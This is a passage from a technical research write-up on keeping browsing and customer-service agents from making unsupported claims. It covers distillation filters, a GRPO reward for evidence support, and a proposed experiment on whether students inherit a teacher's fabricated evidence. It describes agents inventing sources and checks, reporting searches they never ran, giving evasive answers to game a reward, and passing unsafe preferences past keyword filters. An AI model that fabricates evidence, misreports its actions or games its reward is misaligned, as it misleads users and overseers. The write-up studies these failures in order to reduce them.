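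Another change to the training data had a larger effect than the filter. In about 5% to 7% of cases, a student repeated the same tool call after an empty result. T-Tech added artificial examples in which the harness rejected a repeated call and the agent then exited. It masked the repeated calls so the student wouldn't learn to make them. Raising the share of these examples from 2% to 5% lowered the rate from 27.2% to 19.5%, while the share of conversations given a text answer rose slightly. Examples of how to react to an empty result may matter as much as removing false claims, though random variation between trained models could explain some of both effects.

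The experiment has four further limits for someone building a browsing dataset:

- It covers one narrow subject, with a small knowledge base and no web browsing.
- GPT-5.5 was the teacher, the filter and the final judge. The filter may have taught the student to write answers that this judge accepts. Other judges checked the filtered student against a later model, but not against the unfiltered student.
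- The rate includes breaches of company rules as well as unsupported claims. Of the filtered student's answers, 12.2% broke a rule and 6.0% used outside knowledge, with some doing both. No such breakdown exists for the unfiltered student, so the filter may have mainly reduced rule-breaking.
- Human reviewers did not assess the unfiltered student.

T-Tech also tried repairing examples. About a quarter of the factual claims in human operators' replies lacked full support in the sources available to the agent, partly because operators could see more customer records. A model rewrote the replies using only supported claims, but a student trained on them still had a rate of 23.7%, and only 55.2% of its responses met the customer's need. The checker had compared claims with the whole knowledge base, so a claim could pass even if its trajectory never retrieved the relevant passage. Training on such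 examples would still teach the student to state facts it hadn't looked up.

### Reinforcement learning on supported claims

In imitation learning, the student never receives a penalty for its own unsupported claims. Reinforcement learning can add one. T-Tech used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training favours those that score above the group's average. For a text answer, the reward is approximately

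$$R = \min\bigl(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2\,pq\bigr) \times w$$

Here $p$ is a judge's score for how well the evidence retrieved in that attempt supports the answer's claims. $c$ measures how much of the operator's verified information the answer covers, adjusted for whether the answer meets the customer's need. $q$ is the share of the needed knowledge-base sections that the agent retrieved, and $w$ reduces the reward when rules are broken or the output is too long or malformed.

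Suppose an answer covers half of the verified information and needs no knowledge-base search, so $c = 0.5$ and $q = 0$. With full support ($p = 1$) and no penalties, its reward is 0.65. If the agent adds a fact from memory and $p$ falls to 0.8, the reward falls to 0.52, even if the fact is true.

T-Tech applied this training to the original Qwen3.6-27B, not to the imitation-trained student. The resulting agent gave text answers in 88.9% of conversations, and the judge flagged 8.6% of those answers. That leaves about 81 unflagged answers per 100 conversations, compared with 52 for the filtered student. But the agent met the customer's need less often than the filtered student did, at 71.5% compared with 80.4%.

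The judge's flags show which errors became less common:

| Type of flag | Filtered student | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Distorted evidence | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Rule violation | 12.2% | 6.3% |

The large fall in outside knowledge is consistent with a human review of 800 live conversations per model. Reviewers, who didn't know which model had written each answer, found unsupported facts in 5.0% of the filtered student's answers and 0.6% of the other agent's. Distortions fell much less. T-Tech illustrates the difference with two hypothetical errors. An imitation-trained agent, with no source, promises a bonus within eight days. An agent trained by reinforcement learning finds a rule that the status updates within 96 hours, then promises the bonus within 96 hours. The first error resembles the remembered birth year in the lighthouse specimen,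 and the second resembles the altered quotation.

This comparison doesn't show the effect of rewarding claim support alone, because the reward also covered company rules and customers' needs. GPT-5.5 helped score attempts in training and in the final test, but the human review makes it less likely that the improvement merely reflects what GPT-5.5 tends to score highly.

An agent rewarded only for support met the customer's need in just 61.8% of its responses, because short or evasive answers can avoid unsupported claims. The judge flagged 24.8% of its text answers, compared with 76.7% for an agent rewarded only for coverage. Early agents rewarded for both nearly stopped using the knowledge base. Adding the retrieval term lowered the flagged share from 32.5% to 26.7%, but doubling the term's weight raised it to 30.7%. A research agent would probably need a similar incentive to search, with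 tests to make sure that it doesn't search merely to collect the reward.

T-Tech also applied the reward to a student that had already learned from filtered teacher trajectories. The judge flagged 9.4% of this agent's text answers, but the agent answered only 77.0% of conversations. T-Tech suggests that later training only partly changed habits copied from the teacher. If so, relying on reinforcement learning to correct habits learned from a flawed training set is risky.

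Checking long browsing trajectories would take much more work. T-Tech's training ran for 40 steps, with 256 conversations per step and eight attempts at each, for a total of 81,920 attempts. If each attempt contained 286 claims, as in the research trajectories that human annotators examined for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, a full check would cover about 23 million claims. A builder could reduce the work by using lookup for most claims and a judge for a sample of the rest.

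### Evidence from search and coding students

The closest study of search agents measured searches and answers but not claims. Liu and colleagues collected Qwen3-32B's attempts at 18,000 HotpotQA questions, kept those with a sufficiently accurate answer, and trained Qwen3-1.7B on them. After training, the student averaged 1.89 searches per question, compared with the teacher's 3.02. It had averaged 1.72 before training, so it already searched less than the teacher, and imitation slightly narrowed the gap. The researchers also examined 66 questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student got wrong. In 33, the student relied on false internal knowledge or discounted what it had retrieved. Insufficient or poor retrieval contributed to 23 failures, and some failures had both causes.

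A second training set gives stronger evidence that the content of the records matters. Liu and colleagues told the teacher model to act as if it knew nothing about the world, then removed trajectories in which it used phrases such as "I remember" instead of searching.

| | Ordinary records | Records that always search |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per question | 1.89 | 2.47 |
| F1 on HotpotQA (word overlap with the reference answer) | 47.9 | 57.6 |
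| F1 on BrowseComp-Plus | 10.1 | 10.0 |

The prompt and the filter changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The improvement also didn't extend to BrowseComp-Plus, the hardest of these tests for most of the models.

The new records also helped the student cope with bad search results. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the results with failed searches, the student trained on ordinary records lost about 12 points, compared with about 2 for students trained to search. With misleading results, the untrained model lost 15.3 points, the ordinary student 18.7 and the students trained to search 4.8. Imitating ordinary records may therefore have made the student slightly more vulnerable to misleading evidence than before training.

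Habits learned in training can also affect how an agent reacts to a failed search. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents in fictional worlds, one of which accidentally rewarded them for typing the whole question into the search tool. Agents trained in that world still did this in most trajectories on real questions, and when it failed they almost always just reworded the query. Agents trained in another world broke the question into parts and found the answer more often. Because these agents learned from rewards, the experiment shows that habits carry over from training to new questions, but it doesn't show that students copy them from teachers.

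Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared the actions of a coding student with those of its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used the teacher's full range of actions. Their action patterns had a divergence of 0.25, where zero means identical, compared with about 0.52 for models from different generations of the same family. The study covers only one student-teacher pair and doesn't include the student's base model, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from imitation. It also doesn't address whether the student learned from its teacher to report its actions falsely.

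*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes students that became overconfident and stated false facts. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning rewards teachers for guessing and that distillation passes on the resulting overconfidence, but they did not test this explanation separately. The students had also learned from teachers deliberately altered to make distillation fail, and the tasks did not involve browsing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a "calibration-transfer gap", meaning that a student's confidence can be unreliable even when its teacher's confidence matches the teacher's accuracy well.

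### A direct experiment on browsing records

The mathematics experiment suggests how to test inheritance directly. One teacher attempts each question many times, and the builder checks every correct trajectory against its log. For each question with suitable attempts, the builder chooses one trajectory with no confirmed fault and another with fabricated evidence. These form four training sets of equal size:

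| Training set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Clean | The trajectory with no confirmed fault for each question |
| Flawed | The trajectory with fabricated evidence for each of the same questions |
| Flawed, with false statements masked | The flawed trajectories, with no loss on the false statements or later sentences that repeat them |
| Flawed, with sound statements masked | The flawed trajectories, with no loss on a similar amount of sound text |

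The builder trains the same base model on each set and also tests the base model without this training. Every set has the same questions and correct final answers. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) took a similar precaution when comparing teachers, using 8,100 successful trajectories per teacher from the same set of tasks.

The last training set shows whether masking is itself harmful. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), removing the teacher's reasoning from the training data lowered a web agent's success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%, and cutting each block of reasoning to 250 characters lowered it to 26.8%. Masking leaves the words visible to the student but still reduces the amount of reasoning it learns to write. *Iris* masks no more than 10% of the model's turns in any trajectory, and a similar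 limit would be sensible here.

If 30% of correct trajectories contain fabricated evidence, and faults occur independently, a question with eight correct attempts has a 94% chance of supplying a matched pair of one clean and one flawed trajectory. With two correct attempts, the chance is 42%. Hard questions have fewer correct attempts, so they will be scarce among the pairs, and a builder may need to sample them more often. The clean and flawed training sets should each contain several thousand trajectories, because T-Tech's students failed to keep a valid tool-call format when trained on a quarter of the data, which was probably around 2,000 trajectories.

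The trajectories should also have similar lengths. In the study of terminal agents, students trained on the shortest successful trajectories did slightly better than those trained on the longest. The larger student solved 13.9% of tasks when trained on the shortest and 12.7% when trained on the longest. But an invented cross-check often replaces a real search, so a flawed trajectory may have fewer calls, and matching the number of calls exactly would exclude many typical faults. The builder can match total length roughly and report the remaining difference in calls.

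A second comparison avoids this problem by keeping the teacher's words the same. The builder copies the clean trajectories and replaces the tool output behind one claim with an irrelevant page of similar length. In the lighthouse example, the call to open page B and the teacher's statement that the page gives 3 October 1907 would stay, but the output would describe a different lighthouse. The builder should search the earlier outputs, including search snippets, to confirm that none still supports the date.

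The two versions then have the same training targets, since the loss excludes tool outputs, and differ only in the evidence the student sees before the claim. If the student trained on the altered version makes more unsupported claims, the missing evidence caused the increase. However, the altered trajectories contain stranger mistakes than a real teacher would make, so this comparison is better for testing the mechanism than for predicting the size of the effect in practice.

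**Scoring the students.** All the students answer the same new questions with a complete log, and people or judges check their claims without knowing which training set each student used. The main result is the share of trajectories with fabricated evidence. The builder should also report

- the number of claims and the share that are unsupported, with invented pages, quotations and checks counted separately;
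- the searches and page reads that ran, compared with those the student claimed;
- correct answers, wrong answers and questions left unanswered, so that a student can't look more reliable just by answering less;
- the share of unsupported claims that are true, for both teacher and student.

The last figure measures whether the student lacks the knowledge behind the teacher's statements. Some questions should concern an invented world, as in *PhantomEnvironments*, so the student can't answer from memory. Lin and colleagues found that combining all stages of a trajectory can hide overconfidence that appears only late, so the results should also show early and late claims separately.

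In another test, the harness returns no results for every query about one needed fact. The builder records whether the student tries a different search, admits that it couldn't establish the fact, gives an answer from memory and labels it as such, or presents an answer as if it had found it. Only the last response is an unsupported claim. A milder version returns nothing for a random tenth of searches, as Liu and colleagues did, and measures how well the student recovers. The test also needs some questions with normal results, because otherwise a student that always gives up would appear honest.

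**Number of questions and training runs.** If 20% of the flawed student's trajectories contain fabricated evidence, compared with 14% of the clean student's, the builder needs about 610 questions per student for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. BrowseComp-Plus has enough, with 830. More questions don't correct for random differences between training runs, so the builder should also train several students on each training set.

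If the student trained on flawed records fabricates more than the one trained on clean records, the records affect how often it fabricates. If masking the false statements removes most of the difference, while masking sound ones doesn't, the false statements are the main cause. If masking makes little difference, the student may have learned from the surrounding actions, such as ending a search after a check that never happened. The test also needs the untrained model for comparison, because masking leaves an existing habit in place, whereas clean examples can train the student to do something else.

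If the clean and flawed students get equal results, both may still have inherited the teacher's habit of fabricating evidence, because the teacher might pass it on even through clean records. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) gave a teacher an unsafe preference, recorded the teacher on safe tasks, and removed trajectories containing telltale keywords. The student still inherited the preference. To test whether clean records pass on fabrication, a builder can collect clean records on the same questions from a teacher that rarely fabricates, train another student on them, and compare it with the first clean student.
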